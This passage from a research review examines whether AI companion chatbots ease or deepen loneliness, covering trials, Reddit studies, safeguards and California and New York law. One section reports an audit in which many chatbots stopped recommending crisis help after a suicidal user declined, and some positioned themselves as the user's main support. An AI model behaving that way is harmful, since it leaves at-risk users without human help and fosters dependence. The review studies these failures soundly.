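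Warmth had a clearer effect on attachment. People given warm versions scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on both sadness when conversations ended and interest in having an AI companion in future. They also found the chatbots more engaging, but that difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The researchers describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person develops it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

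The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the increase may partly reflect the end of the study. Even so, the experiment shows that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment without improving well-being. This is another reason not to read a high interaction intensity score in the August study as a sign of benefit.

#### A chatbot or another student

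In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write a short journal entry. The team includes Folk and Dunn, who ran the four-country panel.

Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, 404 Media reported. Using the chatbot was no more effective than writing a one-sentence journal entry.

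According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the researchers designed Sam to listen, acknowledge feelings and avoid judgement, and students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either Sam or their partner. So the difference probably isn't due to a cold chatbot or shorter conversations.

Loneliness fell measurably in the human group within two weeks, which makes the chatbot's lack of effect more informative. But with only about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from Sam. A lonely office worker paired with a stranger 300 miles away might also gain less from human contact than first-semester students, who are looking for friends and can find one in another new student at the same university.

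### Giving up AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues instead recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319 gave them up for one day, so that both groups would abstain for some time and have similar expectations. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

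The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The intervals are approximations based on the published p-values.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of giving up AI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
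| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |

The effect on loneliness is small. If you picked one person from each group at random, and both had started out equally lonely, the one who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.3, so finding one of 0.10 took luck, and studies that detect smaller effects than they were designed for tend to overestimate them. The researchers also used all the surveys together instead of comparing the groups at the end, as their registered plan specified. They report that a version of the planned analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction.

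According to the abstract, giving up AI also significantly increased the time people spent socialising. In the results, the average difference in the daily reports was not significant (0.13, p = 0.08), but the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks. Working time didn't change.

Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general psychological well-being, which in one way makes the loneliness result more believable. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better. If they had just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, their mood scores should have improved too.

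#### Displacement without companionship

This experiment tests social displacement and provides little evidence about companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and one in five had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Dolan (2026) also notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that most participants used AI for everyday work tasks.

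People who get help from ChatGPT have less need to ask other people for it. Some participants described asking family for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues instead, but only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI. More mentioned seeking out contact in general (18.8%) or free time or fewer distractions (9.2%). Of all the answers, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones.

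Zhao and colleagues also found that people who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely after two. This fits displacement, but they randomised AI use, not socialising, so this finding is only a correlation.

The heaviest daily users did not gain the most from stopping, as would be expected if AI mainly took up time that people would otherwise spend with others. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

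#### After the two weeks

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations. The interval for this difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, so there is no good evidence that the effect had grown since the experiment.

It is also unclear how much they had gone back to using AI. They reported spending less time on it than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT usage data that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. They may have misremembered their use, in which case their loneliness stayed lower even after they returned to normal use. Or too few people may have shared data to reveal a real reduction, in which case their loneliness may have stayed lower because they kept using AI less.

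Dropout could bias these results. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group had left. The two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The researchers got similar estimates after weighting the results to adjust for dropout, but weighting can correct only for differences they measured.

### Why the results differ

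The experiments seem to disagree about whether chatbots relieve loneliness, do nothing or make it worse:

| What participants did | Comparison group | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with a companion | A chatbot limited to simple tasks | 15 minutes | Lower with the companion |
| Chatted with a companion daily | Answered questions only | 1 week | Lower just after each chat |
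| Texted a supportive chatbot daily | Wrote a journal entry | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
| Chatted with Replika daily | Played word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| Used ChatGPT in assigned ways | Used ChatGPT in other ways | 4 weeks | No clear difference |
| Talked to a warm chatbot | Talked to a cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No clear difference in social health, which includes loneliness |
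| Gave up AI assistants | Gave them up for one day | 2 weeks | Lower without AI |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from when researchers measure loneliness. A woman could feel less alone each evening after talking to a character, but feel as lonely as ever the next morning and have no fewer lonely days over the month. Researchers would find a benefit if they questioned her right after a chat, but not if they waited until the end of the month.

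The comparison groups also make these trials poor tests of whether chatbots displace contact with other people. Someone assigned to word games spends ten minutes alone typing, just like someone assigned to Replika. If those ten minutes replace a phone call, they do so in both groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. The same is true when both groups use a chatbot. The trials can still show whether a chatbot is better than another solitary activity.

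Giving up an AI assistant after months or years is also different from never having had one. New users may keep asking friends for advice for a long time, so a three-week trial would show no displacement even if it happens eventually. Regular users who lose their assistant have to ask somebody else straight away. Two weeks without AI could therefore affect contact with other people more than the first few weeks with it.

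Finally, the trials that compared people assigned a chatbot with people given none were small. A trial of 155 people would have been very unlikely to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, the size Zhao and colleagues found. The lack of a clear difference in the Replika trial is therefore compatible with a small harm from chatbots, a small benefit or no effect.

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in several ways at once. The withdrawal experiment and the Replika trial, for example, also had different users, products and purposes of use. If people who rely on companion chatbots had them withdrawn, they might see more of their friends, as the ChatGPT users did, or they might lose their main source of comfort and have nobody to replace it.

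### What the trials say about isolated people

None of these experiments specifically recruited people with few friends or relatives to confide in, and their main results are averages over all participants. In the single-chat and week-long experiments, participants' average loneliness before a chat was about 36 out of 100, so most were probably not severely lonely.

An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review says the De Freitas experiments found that people who were lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using the chatbot. A drop in loneliness in this group would be weak evidence by itself, because people who score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to score closer to average on the next, whatever they do in between. To isolate the chatbot's effect, they need to be compared with equally lonely people who were assigned something else.

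At least two teams have collected data that would allow such a comparison. Kirk and colleagues measured social ties before their trial with a six-question version of the Lubben scale, from which the August survey took its questions about confidants. Zhao and colleagues also used a Lubben scale, but their published comparisons group users by daily time and account age. Splitting their sample in half by social support would give an uncertain answer, because the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 0.18 standard deviations, nearly twice the average effect.

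Trials with older adults come somewhat closer, since more of them live alone. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials on loneliness, with 95 people using conversational or robotic helpers and 95 in control groups. On average, loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower with the helpers, but the interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the result is compatible with a huge benefit or serious harm. Results also differed widely between the three trials.

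*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain. Both groups used a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly in the group with the more elaborate routine. The study had no comparison group without an assistant, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one.

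A better test would randomly assign people who use chatbots mainly for company to stop for a few weeks, and compare those with few confidants to those with many. If the measurements were as precise as in the ChatGPT experiment, about 1,000 participants would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups. Because one in eight Character.AI users name companionship as their main purpose, researchers would have to screen about 8,500 users to find that many, slightly more than the 7,900 people Zhao and colleagues screened. They would also need a plan for participants who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and have nobody else to tell.

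## Public posts and users' own accounts

Few of the experiments lasted longer than a month, and none set out to study people who had fallen in love with a chatbot or relied on one in a crisis. Some of these people have described their experiences in the August survey, in interviews and on the pseudonymous discussion site Reddit. Their accounts are good evidence of what can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens or whether the chatbot caused it.

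### What the survey participants wrote

The August survey asked participants separately about the positive and negative effects of chatbots on their lives. Many described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, according to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Participants also described excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from other people.

In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, one participant felt they had gained a new friend after losing someone close to them, and another said chatbots helped with panic attacks "better than humans do". Negative examples include a participant who no longer talked to their husband and another who had stopped making friends and become very lonely.

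Some participants described social displacement and gave a reason for it. One sometimes preferred a chatbot because it wouldn't judge them or suddenly stop replying. Another felt more introverted because chatbots met some of their need to talk to people. Someone like this might see friends less without feeling lonely, at least for a while, so a loneliness questionnaire could miss the change.

When feeling low, a third participant sometimes turned to a character, then remembered that it was fictional and felt lonelier. Others described a phase that had passed, including one who had spent all their free time with characters and kept refreshing the page whenever the site went down.

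The questions are worded as if chatbots have had both good and bad effects, which may have prompted participants to think of some. Participants could answer that there were none, and some did. The survey also didn't ask them to weigh the good against the bad, so a person who listed one of each may be much better off, much worse off or about the same.

### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied how people's writing changed after they joined online communities for users of the companion app Replika. They proceeded in five steps:

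1. They searched posts in the largest Replika community from January 2023 to February 2025 for the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep", and found 3,451 people who had used them.
2. They treated each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika communities as the starting date, and collected what that person wrote anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after.
3. They did the same for three comparison groups: people who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in communities for films and cute animals. The last group had no natural starting date, so the researchers assigned one.
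4. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. This estimate is called a *propensity score*.
5. They sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared Replika users with others in the same band. After they dropped bands with too few people, 1,984 Replika users remained, with about 5,700 to 6,800 people in each comparison group.

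The researchers would therefore compare a Replika user who posted every day and sometimes sounded lonely with, say, film fans who did much the same. After matching, the largest difference between the groups was 0.23 standard deviations, just inside the researchers' limit of 0.25.

The researchers detected distress using software trained on posts from communities about loneliness, depression and suicide. The software classified about 90% of test posts correctly. The researchers then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method known as *difference-in-differences*.

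The table shows how much more often Replika users' posts contained signs of distress than each comparison group's posts did. The percentages come from the matched comparison. The figures in brackets come from a difference-in-differences regression and appear to be percentage points.

| Sign of distress | Other AI chatbots | Voice assistants | Films and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% (+0.58) | +106% (+0.58) | +63% (+0.44) |
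| Suicidal thoughts | +52% (+1.39) | +28% (+0.95) | +38% (+0.61) |
| Depression | +6% (+1.28) | −5%, not significant (+1.83) | +15% (+1.67) |

Both methods found a significant increase relative to all three groups for only two signs of distress, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The large percentages correspond to few posts. Someone who writes 600 posts and comments a year would write about three more that sound lonely and four to eight more that sound suicidal.

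The researchers report greater expression of grief, but they rated how pleasant and how intense people's grief-related words were, not how often people used them. Both ratings rose relative to users of other AI products. They also rose relative to the film and animal communities in the matched comparison, but not in the regression. Replika users also used 10% to 13% more words that focus on relationships between people. The researchers count this as a benefit, but people may have just been writing about what their Replika said to them.

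#### Why lonely language might increase

Judging from the published table, signs of loneliness rose by only about 3% in Replika users' posts and fell by 30% to 47% in the comparison groups' posts, so most of the difference comes from the decline in the comparison groups. Signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 12% among Replika users and fell by 10% to 19% in the comparison groups.

This would still mean Replika did harm if its users would otherwise have improved too. But the matching itself could have caused the other groups' improvement. Suppose 2% of a typical Replika user's posts sound lonely, compared with 1% of a typical film fan's. To match them, the researchers have to pick film fans at 2%, many of whom are having an unusually bad year. The next year, these film fans drift back towards 1% while the Replika users stay at 2%, so Replika appears to do harm even if it has no effect.

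Posts in the Replika communities could also explain some of the difference, because people often discuss loneliness there and, by definition, nobody posted there before their starting date. The researchers do not describe excluding these posts. They paraphrase one from someone who has been losing friends and asks whether Replika might help. If that was the person's first post there, it would count as loneliness after starting to use a companion, even though they may not have tried one yet.

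In February 2023, shortly after the start of the search period, Replika removed erotic roleplay, which distressed many users. If someone joined a community to complain that their companion had changed, their posts would add to the signs of distress, even though losing a companion, rather than having one, had caused it.

Finally, people may start using Replika because something bad has happened. Interviewees in the study often turned to companions during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. A breakup the week before someone's first post could make their posts sadder for months, but it would hardly affect their average for the previous year, so the matching would not account for it.

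Aalto University presented the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of its kind, but Yuan and colleagues say in their limitations section that it cannot establish true causality. The results are compatible with the small feedback loop that Folk and Dunn found in their four-country panel, but they provide little evidence for it because many other things could also explain them.

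#### What the interviews added

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American adults who used companion apps, 11 of whom used Replika. On average, they reported moderate loneliness. The researchers describe relationships that began with curiosity or a lack of company, deepened as people confided more, and sometimes led to strong attachment.

One young woman described benefits and harms from the same chatbot. She had learned from Replika to think before making decisions, but she felt it didn't understand her as a person would. She no longer saw much need for friends. When she tried to put human contact first, she ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Her account gives details that a survey would reduce to one or two scores.

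Another interviewee kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he practised with a character who resembled her. This helped him organise his thoughts. A chatbot told a third interviewee to reach out to more people, but he had nobody to reach out to.

Some interviewees faced disapproval when they told others about their chatbots. This suggests another way companions could isolate people, since a user might avoid friends to escape criticism even if the chatbot takes up little time. However, the interviews can't confirm the explanations for the Reddit results, because the researchers interviewed a separate group of people.

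### "My Boyfriend is AI"

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied the Reddit community of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members and where people discuss relationships with chatbots. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to label them. A second model's labels matched these only moderately. Where a post could have several labels, about half of the labels chosen by either model were chosen by both. The percentages below are therefore rough. They are shares of posts, although the researchers sometimes describe them as shares of users.

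About 10% of posts described a relationship with a chatbot that began unplanned, 6.5% described a deliberate search for one, and the rest didn't say. The unplanned relationships most often began with using a chatbot for practical tasks. One member had worked with a chatbot on creative projects and problem-solving for months before romance developed. Another opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding emoji and endearments, and eventually named the chatbot.

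ChatGPT appeared as the companion in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%, so a survey limited to companion apps would miss most of these relationships. Members have a reason to emphasise that they fell in love by accident, because saying so counters the stereotype that only desperate people seek out chatbots.

The table gives some of the benefits and harms that members described:

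| Benefit | Share of posts | Harm or concern | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% | Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Support at any time | 11.9% | Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% | Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% | Manipulation by companies | 2.3% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% | Damaged relationships with family or friends | 2.1% |

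The model classified 25.4% of posts as describing a clear overall benefit, 3.0% a clear overall harm and 2.4% a mixture, so about eight in ten of the posts it could classify were positive. The finding that 71% of posts mentioned no harm is less informative, because about a fifth of the posts belonged to a group centred on sharing pictures of couples, and people seldom list drawbacks when they share a picture.

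Many members feared losing their companion. About 17% of posts concerned changes to the underlying models, especially OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Members described grief, and one had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to the old model. Some Character.AI users could face a similar loss if the platform closes, so attachment carries a risk even for people who otherwise benefit from a companion.

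### The case for companions

Users who defend companions often compare them with the help they have received from people. One member of the Reddit community said they had got more help from a chatbot than from any therapist, and that it would never abuse them, cheat on them or take their money. Another used a companion to help prevent self-harm after opening up to people had ended in abandonment and a suicide attempt. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), another analysis of online posts, found that people often turned to chatbots when their existing support felt insufficient. Some had come to depend on access to AI to cope with isolation.

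Some users also reject the idea that chatbots replace people. A member with borderline personality disorder, which can make relationships intense and unstable, said they found talking to people exhausting because they constantly looked for signs of rejection. Talking to a chatbot was restful and left them with more energy for their human friends. Of the posts that discussed effects on human relationships, about a third described an improvement, a fifth described damage, and the rest were neutral or mixed.

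Other members say they were never short of company. One had a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job, and loved a chatbot anyway. This case may not fit either compensation or displacement. The romance could be an additional pleasure, like a novel or a game.

The most serious claim is that companions save lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. If even a small fraction of them are right, the benefit is very large. A study of average well-being would hardly detect such a benefit, or rare but severe harms, so an average effect close to zero cannot rule out either.

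### What users can't observe

People who post about their companions are likely to be more attached to them than most users. The "My Boyfriend is AI" community also welcomes positive accounts, and its members vote on which posts rank highest. Someone whose relationship with a chatbot went badly may leave without posting, or may post and get few votes. Either would make companions look better than they are. Reports of prevented suicides have a similar bias, because researchers can't ask people who died whether a chatbot failed to help them.

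Language is also an imperfect guide to how people feel. Suppose that 6 of a person's 600 posts express suicidal thoughts, and that software correctly classifies 90% of those posts and 90% of the rest. It would flag about 5 of the 6, but also about 59 of the other 594, so more than nine in ten flagged posts would be false alarms. A steady rate of false alarms would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but the rate may change when people start writing about new subjects. Someone who learns to talk about a loss may also write more sad posts while feeling better.

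Even an honest and observant user can't judge a chatbot's effect by comparing life before and after starting to use it, because the user can't know how life would have gone without it. A man who starts talking to a character the week after his divorce may feel much better six months later and credit the chatbot, but many people feel better six months after a divorce. A woman who has drifted away from her friends may blame her chatbot, though she might have drifted away regardless.

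This problem is smaller for immediate effects. Someone who has chatted on dozens of bad nights and spent others without a chatbot can roughly compare how calm they felt afterwards. Randomised experiments have also found relief right after a chat. Users are therefore more reliable when they say a conversation comforted them than when they say a year of conversations improved or ruined their social lives.

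## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

The Stanford researchers propose five safeguards. Their August study, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, suggests telling users clearly that a chatbot is not a person, detecting signs of distress, and directing distressed users to qualified people. Stanford HAI repeats the recommendation to direct users to human help and adds usage limits and public education. The table shows the finding that best supports each safeguard.

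| Safeguard | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care | Companionship users who were more comfortable confiding in chatbots had lower well-being |
| Detect signs of distress | Some donated chats contained suicidal thoughts or severe emotional distress |
| Direct users to human help | Companionship use showed no sign of making up for a lack of confidants |
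| Limit use | The well-being gap between companionship users and others was wider among intense users |
| Educate the public | Companionship users reported lower well-being on all three measures |

The researchers recommend the statements outright but describe detection, referral and limits as still needing testing. The case for detection and referral is strongest, because someone who tells a character they want to die needs help whether or not the chatbot made them unhappy. The case for usage limits and warnings depends on companionship use doing some harm, which the survey can't show.

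### Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, and any effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than about 5 points out of 100.

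Another group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade people and hide that aim. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 6 points instead of 13. So a notice can work if it gives people information they don't already have. A companion app could, for example, explain how its design keeps people talking, but no one seems to have tested such a notice.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warning banners in conversations closer to companionship. The team includes Diyi Yang, who led the August study. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when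 they were wrong, reduced trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as understood and cared for. The banners also didn't clearly change whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, though the results leave room for a small effect.

Neither experiment recruited companion users, measured loneliness or went beyond a single conversation. The August study of Character.AI users provides a little more evidence. The platform already had disclaimers in its chats when it announced more prominent ones in late 2024, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The researchers were collecting their data around then, and half of the participants still described a chatbot in companionship terms. The study had no comparison group without disclaimers, so the disclaimers may have had some effect, but they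 didn't prevent attachment.

#### Could reminders hurt lonely users?

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot could be harmful (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this might encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to increase attachment.

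A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person might also be painful, because someone who feels supported only by the chatbot may then feel more alone. Campos-Castillo suggests that in the most extreme cases, a user might want to leave this reality to join the character. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message.

The argument that reminders make lonely users worse off rests on related research, and no trial seems to have tested it. Some accounts are consistent with it. For example, the August participant felt lonelier on remembering that a character was fictional. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of teenagers, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. This shows that the knowledge offers little protection, but not that reminders cause harm.

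A platform could fairly easily test whether reminders affect loneliness by showing them to a random half of its regular users for a few weeks and measuring loneliness in both halves. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, since a reminder during a fantasy battle probably carries less risk than one during a conversation about having no friends.

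### Detecting distress and referring people to help

Chatbots now respond very well to a plain statement of suicidal thoughts, at least at first. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply.

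The scripted user then refused, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly all ten refusals on average. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01 refusals, repeating its recommendation after a refusal at most twice in 150 conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

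One would expect such refusals from someone who treats a chatbot as a confidant. The chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). A lonely user who turns down a crisis line could therefore come to rely more on the chatbot.

Persistence alone isn't a good measure of safety. After the conversation moved on, Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal. But of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged people to seek help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. That may be the most important question for someone with few confidants, who may have nobody else to turn to.

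Nepal and colleagues tested general-purpose models without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add, and did not test Character.AI. Their simulated user stated the problem directly. On a platform full of roleplay, software would also have to tell real distress from fiction. If it is too sensitive, it will keep interrupting the roleplay, and users may learn to ignore it.

The audit involved no real users, so it can't show whether a referral gets anyone to seek help, and there seems to be no such test for companion chatbots. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line when they see its number after searching online about suicide. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it, but on average they haven't changed whether people do. Still, a referral is easy to provide, and it could be worthwhile even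 if only a few people follow it.

### Limits on use

Nobody seems to have tested whether limiting time with a companion chatbot improves well-being. The August survey gives little reason to expect that it would, since companionship users reported about the same well-being at every level of intensity. The better argument for limits is that chatbot use may displace time with other people, since Zhang and colleagues found in their follow-up that more involved users spent less time with others.

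The closest experiment to a test of daily limits is Zhao and colleagues' study of a two-week break from AI assistants. Few of the participants used AI for companionship, and stopping entirely is different from having a daily limit.

Research on phones suggests that limits can at least reduce use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with 280 people who used One Sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before opening another app and lets them cancel. Over six weeks, they opened the other apps 57% less. A review of similar tools found that strict lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. The effect of a companion app's break reminders could fade in the same way.

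Limits may also cause harm that doesn't arise with a news app. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, found intense grief among people who had lost access to their chatbot. A lockout until the next day is much milder than losing a character for good, but it could come at a bad moment, such as halfway through a conversation about self-harm. A short wait that users can override seems safer than a lockout, though this too needs testing with people who rely on companions.

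### Educating people or changing the chatbot

Yutong Zhang told Stanford HAI that people need to understand the possible downsides of AI companions so that they'll use them more carefully. No study seems to have tested whether public education about companions changes how people use them or how they feel.

Tests of brief warnings and lessons are not encouraging. The strongest banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues said that flattering chatbots can harm people's relationships and well-being. It made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, but had no clear effect on how they saw their conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI didn't reduce people's reliance on incorrect advice from ChatGPT. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested on-screen risk warnings on ChatGPT and Claude users, but participants saw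 them for only about a week, and the study doesn't establish whether the warnings changed behaviour.

People may also believe a warning but assume it applies to someone else. A longer course or a public campaign might work better than a banner, but its message would need to be accurate, and "chatbots make lonely people lonelier" goes beyond the evidence.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing how chatbots behave, for instance by having them ask questions instead of immediately taking the user's side. There is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions made users sadder to part with the chatbot, more reliant on it and more comfortable confiding in it. But attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, so a company that toned down an extremely affectionate character might make people more attached to it. Warmth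 also made no difference to emotional health by the end of the trial, so even a change that reduced attachment might not make users happier.

### Emotional support that nobody planned

If companies apply these safeguards only to products sold as companions, or only to people who say they want company, they will miss many of the people the safeguards are meant to protect. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that most emotional support from AI begins by accident. For example, someone asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a sympathetic reply. The researchers compare this to a friendship at work, where two people start by collaborating and later confide in each other.

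Shi and colleagues also argue that each good experience with a chatbot makes the next one more likely. A person who feels understood comes to see the chatbot as a better confidant and returns to it, while friends, who may be busy or asleep, seem like more trouble. The researchers call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones.

Their main evidence is the four-week ChatGPT trial from 2025. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

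| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the study is good evidence that talking to ChatGPT about personal matters shifts people's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence that people end up in such conversations without intending to, because the personal group had instructions to discuss personal matters and the group that stuck to other topics hardly changed. The open-ended group is the closest to everyday use, and its preferences did shift.

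In the same trial, the topic of conversation had no significant effect on loneliness or on time spent with people, so a change in preference doesn't necessarily mean a loss of human contact. A month may be too short for a new preference to affect someone's friendships, or people who say they would confide in an AI may keep talking to their friends anyway.

Other sources support the first half of the argument. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which about 25% of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, and Pew's figures imply about 20%. A law that covered only companion apps would also exclude most of the relationships in the "My Boyfriend is AI" community, where ChatGPT is a far more common companion than Character.AI.

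The August study also found that stated purpose is a poor guide, even on a platform built around characters. While 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main purpose, 51.0% used companionship words, and about four in five of those who used them had named some other purpose. A safeguard for users who say they came for company would therefore miss most of the people who used companionship words, although some were probably just describing a role in a story.

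Shi and colleagues propose rules that depend on what a chatbot does, whatever its maker designed it for. A chatbot would notify users when a conversation turned from a task to emotional support, and would regularly encourage them to talk to a friend, relative or professional. Regulators would limit how much it could remember from earlier emotional conversations, and companies would have to publish independent audits of whether heavy users see less of other people. They report no tests of these measures. The notification might be more useful than a label saying that the chatbot is an AI, because users may not have noticed the shift to emotional support, but it could also embarrass them just as they open up.

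### What the rules already require for adults

Several of the proposed safeguards are already law in parts of the United States, though many of the strictest rules protect only minors. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's rules took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

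| Measure for adults | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing chat |
| Referral to crisis services after suicidal statements | Required | Required |
| Limit on time | None | None |

California also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows to be minors. Since nearly all adults know they are talking to AI, California's rule on notices may seldom apply to them. New York's repeated notices are the kind that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. A typical participant in the August study, who used Character.AI for about half an hour a day, would see only the notice at the start.

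The two states also differ on general assistants. California exempts chatbots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so its law probably covers ChatGPT, though Shi and colleagues want the law to make this clear. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could more easily argue that New York's law doesn't cover it, even if many people confide in the assistant.

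Some of these companies have adopted safeguards anyway. Anthropic has published a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to distress and to emotional reliance on AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025).

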